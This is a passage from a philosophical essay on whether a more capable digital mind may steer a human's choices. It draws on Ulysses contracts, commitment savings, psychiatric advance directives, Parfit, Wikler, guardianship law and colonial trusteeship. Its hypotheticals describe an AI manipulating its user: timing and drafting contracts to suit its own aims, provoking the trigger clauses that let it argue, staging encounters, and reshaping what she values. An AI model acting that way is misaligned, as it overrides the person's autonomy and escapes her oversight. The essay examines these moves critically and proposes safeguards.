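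In another example, targeted advertisements persuade Maria to visit the Louvre in Paris. She may well enjoy it, but she misses the chance to discover the postal museum. Fritzen argues that even a disappointing afternoon at the postal museum would have taught Maria something. Fritzen thinks AI makes the problem worse because its nudges are hidden, improve constantly and are hard to escape.

These examples are weaker than the general worry. Guidebooks also send people to the Louvre, and most of us acquired our taste for fruit or sugar without reflecting on it. Fritzen gives no evidence that people who receive such nudges become worse at deciding for themselves. But if they do, the objection applies to the honest persuader too. Even if each conversation with Ana were faultless, after ten years of excellent advice she might no longer know how to start reasoning about her own life, though she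 could still follow any argument about it.

A mind that cared about this could ask for Ana's view before giving its own, and keep quiet about choices where a mistake would do little harm. Choosing a museum herself is good practice, since a bad choice would waste only an afternoon. The mind should still tell her at once if her breathing equipment is about to fail.

### Telling help from manipulation

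The best sign that the mind is helping Ana is that it would drop an effective argument if it discovered the argument was bad. This is hard to observe from outside, though auditors with access to the mind's records could check whether it ranks arguments by relevance or by effectiveness. Ana can more easily ask whether an influence would still work after someone explained it to her. A reminder about her medical certificate works just as well once she knows why the mind sent it, whereas a guilt trip often loses its force when someone points it out. She can also ask whether the worries the mind raises are relevant to her choice and favor the option it says they favor.

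These tests don't settle when warmth is manipulative. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen points out that people constantly use small non-rational influences to put each other at ease, and he doesn't think they are usually bad. Being pleasant company will make a mind more persuasive. If it has been kind to Ana for years partly so that she will listen when it matters, even the mind may not know how much of its kindness is a tactic.

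Arranging circumstances is also hard to classify. Joel Rudinow describes a man who gets into a psychiatric ward by convincing a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules require her to admit him. He has manipulated both of them but given only the officer a false belief. Philosophers haven't agreed on how the two cases differ. When the mind arranged for Ana to run into her old colleague, everything she learned about rescue work was true. Her only false belief was that they had met by chance, and she might have liked the job just as much if she had known the meeting was arranged.

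The tests are also inconclusive when the mind uses doubtful means to support a decision Ana has already made. Suppose she decided for herself last spring to give up diving, but is wavering now that the new season is about to start. If the mind makes her feel guilty about going back on her word, it pressures her, but in support of a choice that was entirely her own.

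## Agreeing in advance to be steered

When Ana decided last spring to give up diving, she expected to waver. The boats start hiring in October, and every year that makes her want to go back. So she asked the digital mind to hold her to her decision for the six-month season. If she talked about diving again, it should argue with her, leave her to fill in the diving forms herself, and carry on even if she told it to stop.

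In October Ana tells the mind to stop. It can reply that it is only doing what she asked, which is a better defence than meaning well, because she consented in advance. But she has now clearly withdrawn that consent.

### Why people bind themselves

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says until the ship has passed. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story to illustrate what he called imperfect rationality. Ulysses knows he won't be rational enough to sail on once he hears the song, so he prepares for it.

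In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes how people choose hotel rooms. Someone who expects to want to watch a film tonight normally asks for a room with a television. But someone who is trying to stop watching late films asks for a room without one, so that he can't act on that wish when it comes. Schelling says that people like this act as if two selves took turns in command, though he prefers not to say whether there really are two.

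Anyone who agrees to help such a person has to side with one of that person's selves against another. In a film of *Moby Dick* that Schelling describes, three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them not to do it. Schelling thinks nobody doubts that the sailors did the right thing. In most familiar cases people side with the earlier self, as when they refuse to give a drunk friend his car keys. But Schelling admits that he isn't impartial, because "I write only when I am awake", and the self that would rather stay in bed has nobody to speak for it. He also grants that people who could bind themselves to exercise or piano practice might come to find it boring and regret it.

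People can bind themselves more or less tightly. *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) recommends self-nudges, which are changes people make to their own surroundings, such as leaving their phone in another room or their credit card at home. Self-nudges are easy to undo. A commitment device penalizes the later choice or makes it temporarily impossible, as when a bank refuses to release someone's savings before December. In a true Ulysses contract, another party agrees to override the person's later objections and often has to judge when to do so. Many legal systems limit such arrangements. Reijula and Hertwig note that in many countries people can't make a binding agreement to keep themselves out of casinos.

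### A savings account that stays shut

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a commitment device with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 of the bank's clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its main distinguishing feature was the restriction, yet 202 people, or 28 percent, opened one. Women who were impatient in a survey about money they could have now, but patient about the same choice six months away, were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one, presumably because some of them knew they had this weakness.

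After a year, people offered the new account had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group had. That is about four-fifths of the average balance beforehand, though the estimate is imprecise. Another group received only a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. The difference in average savings between this group and the people offered the new account could be due to chance, but those offered the account were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. Half of the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so the benefits probably went to a minority.

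People showed little sign of regretting opening the accounts. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moving away, but nobody used them in the first six months. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and the owners renewed 109 of them. The renewals suggest that people were satisfied, though someone with 100 pesos in the account could just as easily have renewed out of indifference.

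According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered a commitment savings account. So a commitment device may protect people from their relatives as well as from their own temptations. It can do this partly because the bank takes no view on what people buy and only has to check whether the withdrawal date has come, without judging anyone's state of mind.

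### Directives written for a crisis

Psychiatric patients and clinicians have the most experience with true Ulysses contracts. In a self-binding directive, someone who is well asks clinicians to treat them during a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances it was written for.

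*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a survey of 932 people in Britain with the condition. Self-binding directives were a good idea according to 77 percent, while 10 percent thought they were not. Among the 463 supporters whose reasons were analysed, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. One who already had such an arrangement wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Among 65 opponents, 26 said that their thinking during a crisis was still valid. One described being happy and productive when manic, and expected that a psychiatrist would press for treatment anyway. Another had a very controlling family and was afraid of what might happen.

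Support among all people with bipolar disorder may be lower. Fewer than 6 percent of the people invited completed the survey, and the question began with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea.

The Netherlands has had legally enforceable self-binding directives since 2008, but very few people have written one and clinicians rarely act on them. van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most valued the directives for giving patients more say and allowing earlier treatment. A psychologist recalled a patient whose hospital stay could double if she waited for medication.

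Many of the complaints were that the directives didn't bind anyone. One woman's sister warned the clinicians that the woman was getting ill, but they had seen her the day before and thought she was fine. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Courts are also slow. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), which compares Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, reports that legal approval in the Netherlands can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop in days.

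This is fairly good evidence that many people want a Ulysses contract for times when they can't make decisions properly. Most respondents to Gergel and colleagues' survey seem to have assumed that clinicians would use a directive only at such times. But Ana is excited in October, not ill. Her contract is more like those that *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* criticises, which others would enforce while the patient was most likely still legally competent. Support for directives in a psychotic crisis is weak evidence about whether anyone should hold a competent adult to a career decision.

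### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks for her consent.

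Parfit compares this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds judgement. But nothing clouds the middle-aged Russian's judgement, and most of us think that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. On that view, the wife's promise still binds her only if the man asking is, in some sense, a different man from the one she made it to.

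Parfit thinks this way of seeing her husband makes sense. On the view he explores, being the same person over time consists of bodily continuity and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. When these connections become weak enough, we may speak of a later self, who cannot release the wife from her promise any more than a stranger could. Parfit says this view supports her refusal, but he does not claim it proves her right.

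Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the argument also works against the young man. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the land will belong to that self, and the young man had no right to give it away. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed too, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. And the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories or character, so he should keep at least some power to release her.

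*How should we treat our future selves?* proposes that a future self has a "right to an open present", meaning a right to live by her own principles, and that people should avoid choices that would endanger her ability to do so.

On the other side, *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) argues that people build their agency partly by making binding promises, even though each promise takes away later choices. Someone who has promised to pick up a friend can't spend the afternoon reading. This is a good reason to let people bind themselves, but the friend's reliance on the promise is a reason to keep it that mostly doesn't apply to Ana's agreement with the mind.

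I think Beck is right, and his objection applies to Ana's contract too. If Ana in October is the same person she was in spring and is thinking clearly, she can release the mind from the contract. If she were a different person, Ana in spring would have had no right to bind her. A short delay might still be acceptable, because it would barely restrict the later Ana's life. But overriding her for a whole season is justified only if her judgement is impaired, and the contract leaves the mind to decide whether it is.

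### Drafting the terms

A superior persuader can influence a contract before anyone signs it, because it can predict which terms the other person will accept. Suppose the mind estimates the following for contracts of different lengths:

| Length | Chance that Ana signs | Chance that she then leaves diving for good | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Six months | 80% | 60% | 48% |
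| Two years | 30% | 90% | 27% |

If the mind mainly wants her off the boats, it will suggest six months. Ana will probably agree, and she may never consider that one month would have suited her better. The mind can also choose when to ask. If she were 70 percent likely to sign the two-year contract after a frightening week at sea, the chance of both would rise to 63 percent, so the mind would do best to wait for such a week. Her signature would be real in every case, but the terms would reflect the mind's aims at least as much as hers.

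Dutch law requires an independent physician to check that a person has the mental capacity to write a directive. That check wouldn't help Ana, who is competent even after a bad week. Requiring her to confirm the contract twice, on dates the mind didn't choose, would help more.

She could also get independent help. Scholten and colleagues suggest including a trusted relative or a neutral person, such as a peer support worker, when someone drafts a directive. A neutral person is probably safer, since relatives may have their own reasons for wanting Ana at home.

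Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, discuss a similar problem with AI systems built to enforce treaties. If one party is much more sophisticated, it could hide something in the design that the other would never find. They suggest that the less sophisticated party might design the system and the other inspect and accept it. By the same reasoning, Ana should write the terms herself, and the mind should only accept or refuse them. Bostrom and Shulman note that their procedure fails if the weaker party can't design a good enough system. Ana could probably write one page about diving, but years of conversation with the mind may have strongly influenced what she thinks to include.

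### Deciding when the contract applies

Suppose the contract applies whenever Ana "isn't thinking clearly about diving". The mind then has to interpret those words, and whatever she does, it can probably argue convincingly for its interpretation. Vague triggers are hard to apply even without a skilled persuader involved. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed someone whose directive allowed for a bit of excitement, and who found it hard to tell when normal excitement became the beginning of a manic episode.

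The mind can also bring about the trigger itself. Suppose it may argue with Ana only after she mentions going back. It can ask her over breakfast whether she misses the sea, and when she says yes, it has permission to argue. It might sincerely believe that having the argument early was better.

A narrow trigger leaves less room for this. The contract might apply only if Ana asks to sign up for another season within two days of a call from a boat, and only if the mind hadn't raised the subject that week. But people can't foresee everything, so a narrow trigger can miss cases it was meant to cover. A Dutch psychiatrist worried that a patient's next psychosis would look a little different from the one in her directive, and that the whole plan would lapse. That is a serious risk when the person might go without treatment in a crisis. If Ana's trigger misses a case, she is just as free to change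 her mind as other divers are, so her trigger can be much narrower.

### Enforcement by persuasion

The ropes that held Ulysses didn't change what he wanted, so once the ship was past the island and his crew had untied him, he could judge for himself whether the plan had been a good one. Ana has asked the mind to hold her to the contract by arguing with her. If the arguments work, she will come to want what the contract requires, and she may go on wanting it after the contract ends.

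Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to make it easier to alter people's motives, by persuasion or by direct intervention in the brain. They warn that people may agree to a change without foreseeing its drawbacks, then be unwilling to reverse it because they now judge it by their new motives. Suppose Ana asks the mind to help her stop missing the sea, and it succeeds so well that she no longer sees the appeal of diving. She may still have every right to undo the change, but she no longer has a reason to, and she is less likely than other people to notice if it was a mistake.

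Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved copy of a digital mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. Ana has no saved copy, so the nearest equivalent would be to record in spring what she would hate to lose and have a friend read it to her later. This safeguard also lets the earlier self make the final decision. A saved copy of the young Russian would veto any loss of his socialism, even one that came from twenty years of honest thought. The safeguard therefore suits changes that somebody has deliberately produced better than changes that come from living. More generally, Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

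A simpler protection is to separate the persuasion from the commitment. Ana could have the right to end the mind's arguments at any time by saying so, while the rest of her agreement stays in force. For example, she might still have to wait two weeks before signing a diving contract. The wait would be the same length however eloquent the mind was, and the diving company's personnel office could enforce it. This would be a commitment device much like the Philippine savings account.

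But Ana asked for the arguments because she expected to want them to stop, so if she can switch them off, she loses part of what she wanted in spring. One compromise is to let her hear her own reasons once, in a recording she made at the time. That may be less effective than a superior persuader, but two weeks and a reminder are much more help than most people get with their resolutions.

### Deciding whether a change of mind is real

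Suppose Ana says in November that she has thought it over calmly and wants to dive. If the mind decides whether to release her, it has to judge whether this is a considered decision or the excitement she warned it about. Parfit mentions that the Russian's wife might take his change of mind as proof that he can't make considered judgements any more. If the mind reasoned like this, Ana could never get released, because asking would count against her.

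A mind that avoids this mistake still has to choose how much evidence to demand. Suppose 100 divers with contracts like Ana's ask for release, 80 because they are caught up in the excitement of the hiring season and 20 because they have really reconsidered. Under a moderate standard, the mind correctly refuses 72 of the 80 and wrongly refuses 2 of the 20. Under a strict standard, it refuses 79 of the 80 but also 10 of the 20. The strict standard therefore prevents seven more hasty returns to the boats but overrules eight more considered decisions. Which standard is better depends on how bad a diving accident is compared with losing work that someone loves, which is what Ana and the mind disagreed about in the first place.

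The mind can also influence the evidence. It could ask Ana about her children just before asking whether she is sure, or point out, truthfully, that she sounded just as certain last October. She might then withdraw her request before anyone rules on it. If the mind says it is deciding as Ana would if she were calm, which guardians call substituted judgement, she has no easy way to show that it is wrong about her.

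Someone else should therefore decide. Van Melle and colleagues describe a proposal for Dutch directives in which a trusted person and the psychiatrist jointly ask for treatment to begin, and a judge hears the patient and rules within 24 hours. Ana's contract could use a similar procedure for release. Speed matters because if the boats hire for two weeks and the ruling takes four, the hiring will be over before anyone rules, and the mind will have got its way. The contract could prevent this by releasing her automatically if nobody rules in time.

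The judge would have to hear from Ana without the mind present, and shouldn't depend on the mind for the facts, since it could presumably persuade a judge as easily as it persuades Ana. It would also help to hold her decision in spring to the same standard as her decision to sign, so that if a bad week at sea was reason enough to sign, a good week ashore is reason enough to leave.

An expiry date ends the contract without anyone having to judge Ana's state of mind. Dutch law requires people to state the maximum length of compulsory treatment in their directive, and Ana's contract ends after six months whatever the mind thinks of her reasons. But nearly all the Philippine savers renewed when their accounts matured, and Ana might do the same if the mind brought her the form at the right moment. The contract should therefore lapse unless she asks to renew it, preferably after the mind has said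 nothing about diving for a few weeks. Even then, the expiry date would end only the mind's permission to argue with her. If six months of argument had already changed what she loves, she would no longer want to go back to the boats in April, even though she would be free to.

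## Parents and guardians as models for superior minds

Ana's contract with the digital mind depended on her consent, but she steers her eight-year-old son without asking for his. She keeps the biscuits on a high shelf, praises the books she would like him to read, and invites the friends she thinks are good for him. Hardly anyone would say she wrongs him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill thought the burden of proof falls on those who object to paternalism when the person being steered is a child, but on the paternalist when that person is an adult of sound mind.

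The mind could argue that it is like a parent to Ana. She can rightly steer her son because she loves him and knows better than he does what will go well for him. The mind cares about her too, and its knowledge and foresight may exceed hers by more than hers exceed an eight-year-old's. It also never uses force, whereas Ana sometimes carries her son off the beach. If knowing better and caring are enough to justify what she does, they seem to justify what the mind does even more easily.

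Anyone who rejects the mind's argument has to explain why others may steer children but not adults. Saying that Ana is an adult isn't enough, because people's abilities grow gradually, their judgement barely changes on their eighteenth birthday, and some people of fifty are far wiser than most people of twenty.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, thinks superior minds should resemble parents. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he urged technology companies to give AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He doesn't expect people to keep such machines subservient for ever. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he wants people to relate to superintelligent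 AI as a child relates to its mother. An essay on illuminem summarises his reason: a baby's control over its mother is the only workable model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought this was the wrong framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly the head of OpenAI, preferred to aim for cooperation between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic and proposed building AI with both empathy and submission to humans. When Hinton repeated the idea in 2026, it set off an argument among cognitive scientists about whether AI is a new kind of being or just a prediction tool, which presumably couldn't care about anyone, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

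Hinton doesn't think the instinct exists yet. In September 2026 he said that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them, according to Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). In 2025 he suggested that a caring AI wouldn't want to remove its own concern for people. But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he has since questioned whether the instinct would last in systems that can rewrite their own code.

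Even if it did last and Hinton's proposal worked, Li's worry about agency would remain. Hinton mainly wants to stop AI from killing or replacing people, and a maternal superintelligence would be far better than an indifferent one. But a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. Crying gets it fed and comforted, but it has no say in where the family lives or which doctor it sees. Similarly, a mind with perfect maternal instincts could keep everyone safe and still arrange every important choice they made.

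ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts Hinton's idea of AI as a mother looking after a helpless baby with AI as an obedient assistant. AI could also be like a good doctor or an old friend, who can care a great deal about someone and know much more than they do without obeying or raising them.

### Knowing better and knowing enough

The philosopher Daniel Wikler gave the central reply to the parental analogy in his 1979 paper *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded*, whose title uses the usual term at the time for people with mild intellectual disabilities. He asked what could entitle people of average intelligence to restrict these people's liberty for their own good. American law had traditionally treated them as second-class citizens, and many still lacked a wide range of basic rights, as Friedman (1977) describes in *Human and Legal Rights of Mentally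 Retarded Persons*.

One possible justification is that average people are more intelligent than those whose liberty they restrict. But by that reasoning, exceptionally gifted people may restrict the liberty of average people, which few average people would accept. The principle looks even worse once there are digital minds. If anyone with a superior loses the right to run their own life, a digital mind would lose that right as soon as somebody built a better one, and only the most capable mind in the world would be free.

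Wikler proposes instead that competence is a threshold. A decision requires a certain amount of understanding, and anyone who has that much is competent to make it. Someone who understands what she is agreeing to in a lease may sign it. A law professor would understand the lease better, but that doesn't give the professor the right to sign for her. On this view, people below the threshold may need protection, but those who meet it keep their rights however clever others become.

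Family life suggests that the threshold view is right. A gifted girl of twelve may be better than her mother at every school subject, but her mother still decides when she goes to bed, because the girl doesn't yet have the experience and self-control to manage her own life. When she is thirty, her mother may still know better about money and men, but can no longer decide for her. The mother's authority depends on what the daughter can manage, and hardly at all on which of them is cleverer. If that is correct, the size of the digital mind's lead over Ana doesn't matter in itself.

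But thresholds need a defence. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, examines a similar proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who gave equal basic rights to everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for an idea of what makes a life good. Arneson asks why having more of these capacities should stop mattering above the minimum. He has the same worry about Kantian views, which give equal status to everyone capable of rational agency. He compares them to a rule that makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen. If height is what counts, it is unclear why people who are seven feet tall shouldn't rank higher.

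Wikler has a good answer for a lease, because legal skill beyond what the lease demands makes little difference to whether someone should sign it. The answer is weaker for Ana's career, where more foresight would help. A mind that could tell her the year in which she was likely to have an accident would probably choose better than she does. So besides the claim that extra ability is useless, the threshold has to rest on the value of people running their own lives once they are able to, which better results don't automatically outweigh.

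In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) would drop the threshold and weigh together how harmful a decision is, how much it matters by the person's own values, how seriously overruling it would infringe their autonomy, and how well they can decide. This protects Ana less certainly, because a terrible enough outcome could justify overruling her. But the abilities being weighed are the decider's own, so an adviser doesn't gain authority just by being cleverer.

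### Whether the threshold can rise

Wikler recognised that the threshold depends partly on how a society arranges its affairs. Average people can manage leases, bank accounts and tax forms largely because people of roughly average ability designed them. New designs can demand more of users. Eureka Street's *Puncturing Australia's cult of the mind* (2012) argues that online banking and shopping place a hidden burden of knowledge, memory and comprehension on each user, which is hard on people with intellectual disabilities or dementia.

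Digital minds could raise the demands much faster. Suppose 95 of every 100 adults can understand a two-page diving contract, but the diving companies' AI systems start negotiating 200-page contracts with each other, which only 40 of the 100 can understand. If everyone who cannot understand a contract needs a guardian to sign it, 55 people would lose the right to sign for themselves without becoming any less capable, and whoever writes the contracts would be deciding who counts as competent.

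Wikler took up a version of this problem thirty years later, in a chapter on cognitive enhancement subtitled "Do Civil Liberties Presuppose Roughly Equal Mental Ability?" If many people enhanced their minds, they might prefer institutions too complicated for everyone else. The question of fairness is then how much convenience the more able should give up so that others can keep running their own lives.

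A benevolent mind should try to make a decision easier before it concludes that Ana can't make it. This would take little effort, since a mind that can write 200 pages can presumably also write a clear two-page version. Ana would still depend on the mind's choice of what to include, but that is better than having it sign for her. Many of her most important choices also haven't become more complicated. The pension rules for divers may be baffling, but working out how much she loves the sea takes no more technical knowledge than it did a century ago.

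Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, argues that people who demonstrate competence have a right to be left alone, but that riskier decisions require more competence. This is plausible when a patient refuses an operation that would save his life. But the mind wants Ana to do the safer thing, so she might count as competent to take its advice but not to reject it. The test would then partly measure whether she agrees with the mind. The required level of competence could also keep rising as medicine improved, because a diver who might otherwise live to 200 risks many more years than one who would die at 85.

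A superior mind's knowledge creates a further problem. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander who can't warn him may hold him back until it is clear whether he knows about the damage. A sufficiently knowledgeable mind would constantly see people taking risks they don't know about. If a choice were informed only when the person knew everything relevant that the mind knew, no human choice would qualify. But Mill would let the man cross once he knows about the danger, so the mind should usually just tell people. When a danger is too complicated for any human to understand, Ana can still decide whether to trust the warning, as patients decide whether to trust their surgeons.

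### Wards who never grow up

A parent's authority is temporary. Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) argues that children have some rights they can exercise only as adults, and that other people must hold these rights in trust until then. A baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to do so later. An education that prepared a child for only one way of life would do something similar, though less brutally. Ana may make her son go to school because he will one day want to choose his own work, and for the same reason she shouldn't bring him up to be fit only for diving.

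This argument doesn't extend to Ana herself, even though a fatal accident would close off every future she could have had. If it did, the mind could also justify stopping people of any age from doing anything dangerous. Feinberg's right protects someone who hasn't yet been able to choose. Ana's parents kept those options open for the adult she is now, and if she had to keep them all open forever, she could never use any of them.

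A mind that acted as Ana's trustee would also have nobody to hand control of her life to. She has been able to manage her own affairs since she was a young woman, so a trusteeship meant to last only until then would already have ended. One meant to last until she could match the mind's judgement would never end, because the mind will probably go on improving faster than she does.

In *What Is a Child?* (1999), Tamar Schapiro follows Kant in arguing that children don't yet have a settled point of view from which to decide between their impulses, so they don't yet have a will that is fully their own. This explanation of childhood doesn't rest on intelligence. She compares a child to a territory without a government, where many parties make demands and nobody has the authority to settle them. Children work their way out of this condition partly through play, by trying out being different people.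 Adults should help them leave it and never act so as to keep them in it.

On this account, Ana isn't a child in relation to any mind, however easily it can out-argue her, because she has commitments she can use to judge its proposals. But a superior persuader could put her back in something like a child's position by changing what she cared about every few months. She would then never have a settled point of view, and the mind would have caused the condition it was using to justify steering her.

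Some people have guardians all their lives. McDonough and Taylor (2021), in *Disabling Intervention*, point out that philosophers usually defend paternalism toward children as a temporary way to help them become rational, independent adults. By that reasoning, people with intellectual disabilities, whom nobody expects to reach that standard, look like "unfinished adults" whom others may steer indefinitely. Low expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Schools often teach these students little or nothing about citizenship or sex, partly because they assume somebody else will always make the students' decisions. McDonough and Taylor don't reject all paternalism, but argue that some adults reason and communicate in unusual ways that teachers wrongly dismiss as deficient.

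Almost everyone could be in this position if digital minds set the standard. They might find humans slow, forgetful and never fully mature. It would help them to remember why it is wrong to say that a woman of forty has a "mental age" of eight. She may score the same as an eight-year-old on a test, but she also has forty years of experience, and friendships, habits and ambitions that no eight-year-old has. Likewise, Ana could be as far behind a digital mind as her son is behind her and still be an adult.

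### What the law asks of guardians

Guardianship law is the closest existing model for one adult's authority over another's life, and in many places it gives guardians less power than parents have. Hawkins and Charland (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision-Making Capacity*, note that many Western legal systems presume that adults can make their own medical decisions, and that doctors are supposed to judge capacity one decision at a time. Someone with a head injury might be unable to manage investments but able to decide where to live. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues that limited guardianship, which covers only what a person can't manage, gives people more freedom without taking away protection they need.

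A guardian who follows the *best interests* standard does what is best for the person. A superior mind might well do this better than any relative, especially if it drew on a detailed picture of the person's life. But Ana and the mind disagree about what her best interests are. The mind thinks a long life matters more than diving, and Ana doesn't, so this standard would let the mind settle the disagreement in its own favour.

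A guardian who follows the *substituted judgement* standard does what the person would choose if they could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, this means trying to reconstruct the person's own view of their interests, whereas the *best interests* standard allows a more generic view. Human guardians aren't very good at this reconstruction. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices correctly 68 percent of the time. Brian Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an AI model trained on a patient's own writings and records might do better. A digital mind that had known Ana for years would be an excellent candidate for this role if she were ever unconscious.

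While Ana is awake, however, anyone can ask her what she would choose. If the mind is 99 percent sure that she would refuse to leave diving, that is a reason to accept her refusal. Its predictions are also weaker evidence of what she wants if it can make them come true. Suppose it predicts that Ana will want to resign, and it can persuade 95 percent of divers to want this. Such predictions will be right about 95 percent of the time, even if the mind never understood what any of the divers wanted before.

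In *supported decision-making*, the person keeps the right to decide, and a supporter helps them understand and weigh the options and communicate a choice. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires governments to provide the support disabled people need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention told governments to replace guardianship with support. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wants decisions to follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences rather than someone else's idea of their best interests.

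Not everyone accepts this. Canada and Australia, for example, reserved the right to let guardians decide in some cases. If a person with profound disabilities cannot form any view about an operation, it may be more honest to say that somebody else made the decision than to credit it to them. But Ana can form views, so this is no objection to using supported decision-making for her.

A digital mind would be superb at many of a supporter's tasks. It could explain a contract as simply as the person liked, remember what she had said a year ago, and patiently ask questions until she worked out what was really worrying her. But Article 12 also requires safeguards to keep support free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, with regular review by an independent body. A supporter who could talk almost any diver out of diving would struggle to show that its influence wasn't undue, even if it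 meant well. A superior mind would therefore find this standard, which is meant for people who can decide for themselves, the hardest to meet, though it could be an outstanding guardian for people who can't.

### Treating whole peoples as children

*Mill versus Paternalism* quotes Mill's principle that power may be used over "any member of a civilized community" against his will only to prevent harm to others. *On Liberty* denies this protection to children and, as the word "civilized" implies, to "backward" societies, which Mill compares to children. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern such societies as long as it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Mill also worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. His principle offers Ana the best protection, but he withheld it from millions of adults by using the same analogy that the digital mind uses.

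Mill thought despotism should end once people could improve through conviction or persuasion. Ana easily passes this test, so the mind may not force her to do anything. But the test doesn't limit persuasion, and a superior persuader would find nearly everyone easy to improve.

After the First World War, the victors used similar reasoning to divide up the former German colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. The Covenant of the League of Nations placed these territories under "mandates" because their peoples supposedly couldn't yet stand by themselves "under the strenuous conditions of the modern world". It called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation". The argument relied on a rising threshold for self-government, and the governments that made it had done much to create the strenuous conditions. South Africa received the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia,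 in 1920 and didn't leave until 1990, nineteen years after the International Court of Justice found its presence illegal.

Comparing a benevolent mind to colonial powers is unfair because they wanted land, labour and minerals, and their claims to superior judgement were largely false. The mind wants nothing from Ana and really is more capable, so the colonial record doesn't show that it would exploit her.

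But part of what went wrong didn't depend on greed. The trustee decided when the ward was ready for independence, and judged readiness by how closely the ward resembled the trustee. A sincere mind could make the same mistake by taking Ana's love of a dangerous job as proof that she wasn't ready to choose a job. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a sincere trustee from a greedy one, because both would say they were acting to improve the ward. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying the independence of colonised peoples. Some of the new states governed themselves badly, but few people now see that as a reason to bring the trustees back.

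Kant rejected paternal rule even when the ruler is sincere. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, he describes a government that is benevolent toward its subjects as a father is toward his children. It treats them as too immature to know what is good or bad for them, so they must wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy. Kant calls this the greatest despotism imaginable. He objects that people are entitled to seek happiness in their own way, as long as they leave others free to do the same, and he doesn't assume that the ruler is selfish or even mistaken.

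Kant's objection to paternal government was about laws, which people must obey. Ana may ignore anything the digital mind tells her, so his objection doesn't condemn a mind that gives advice. But the passivity he feared can develop without force, since Ana could get so used to good advice that she waits to be told how to be happy.

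## Rules on how a superior mind may influence people

The digital mind never forces Ana to do anything, so rules to protect her from it have to govern advice and persuasion. Most existing rules let a persuader influence people but restrict how. For example, they require it to be open about its methods, or forbid it to lie or exploit people's weaknesses.

### Defending a nudge in public

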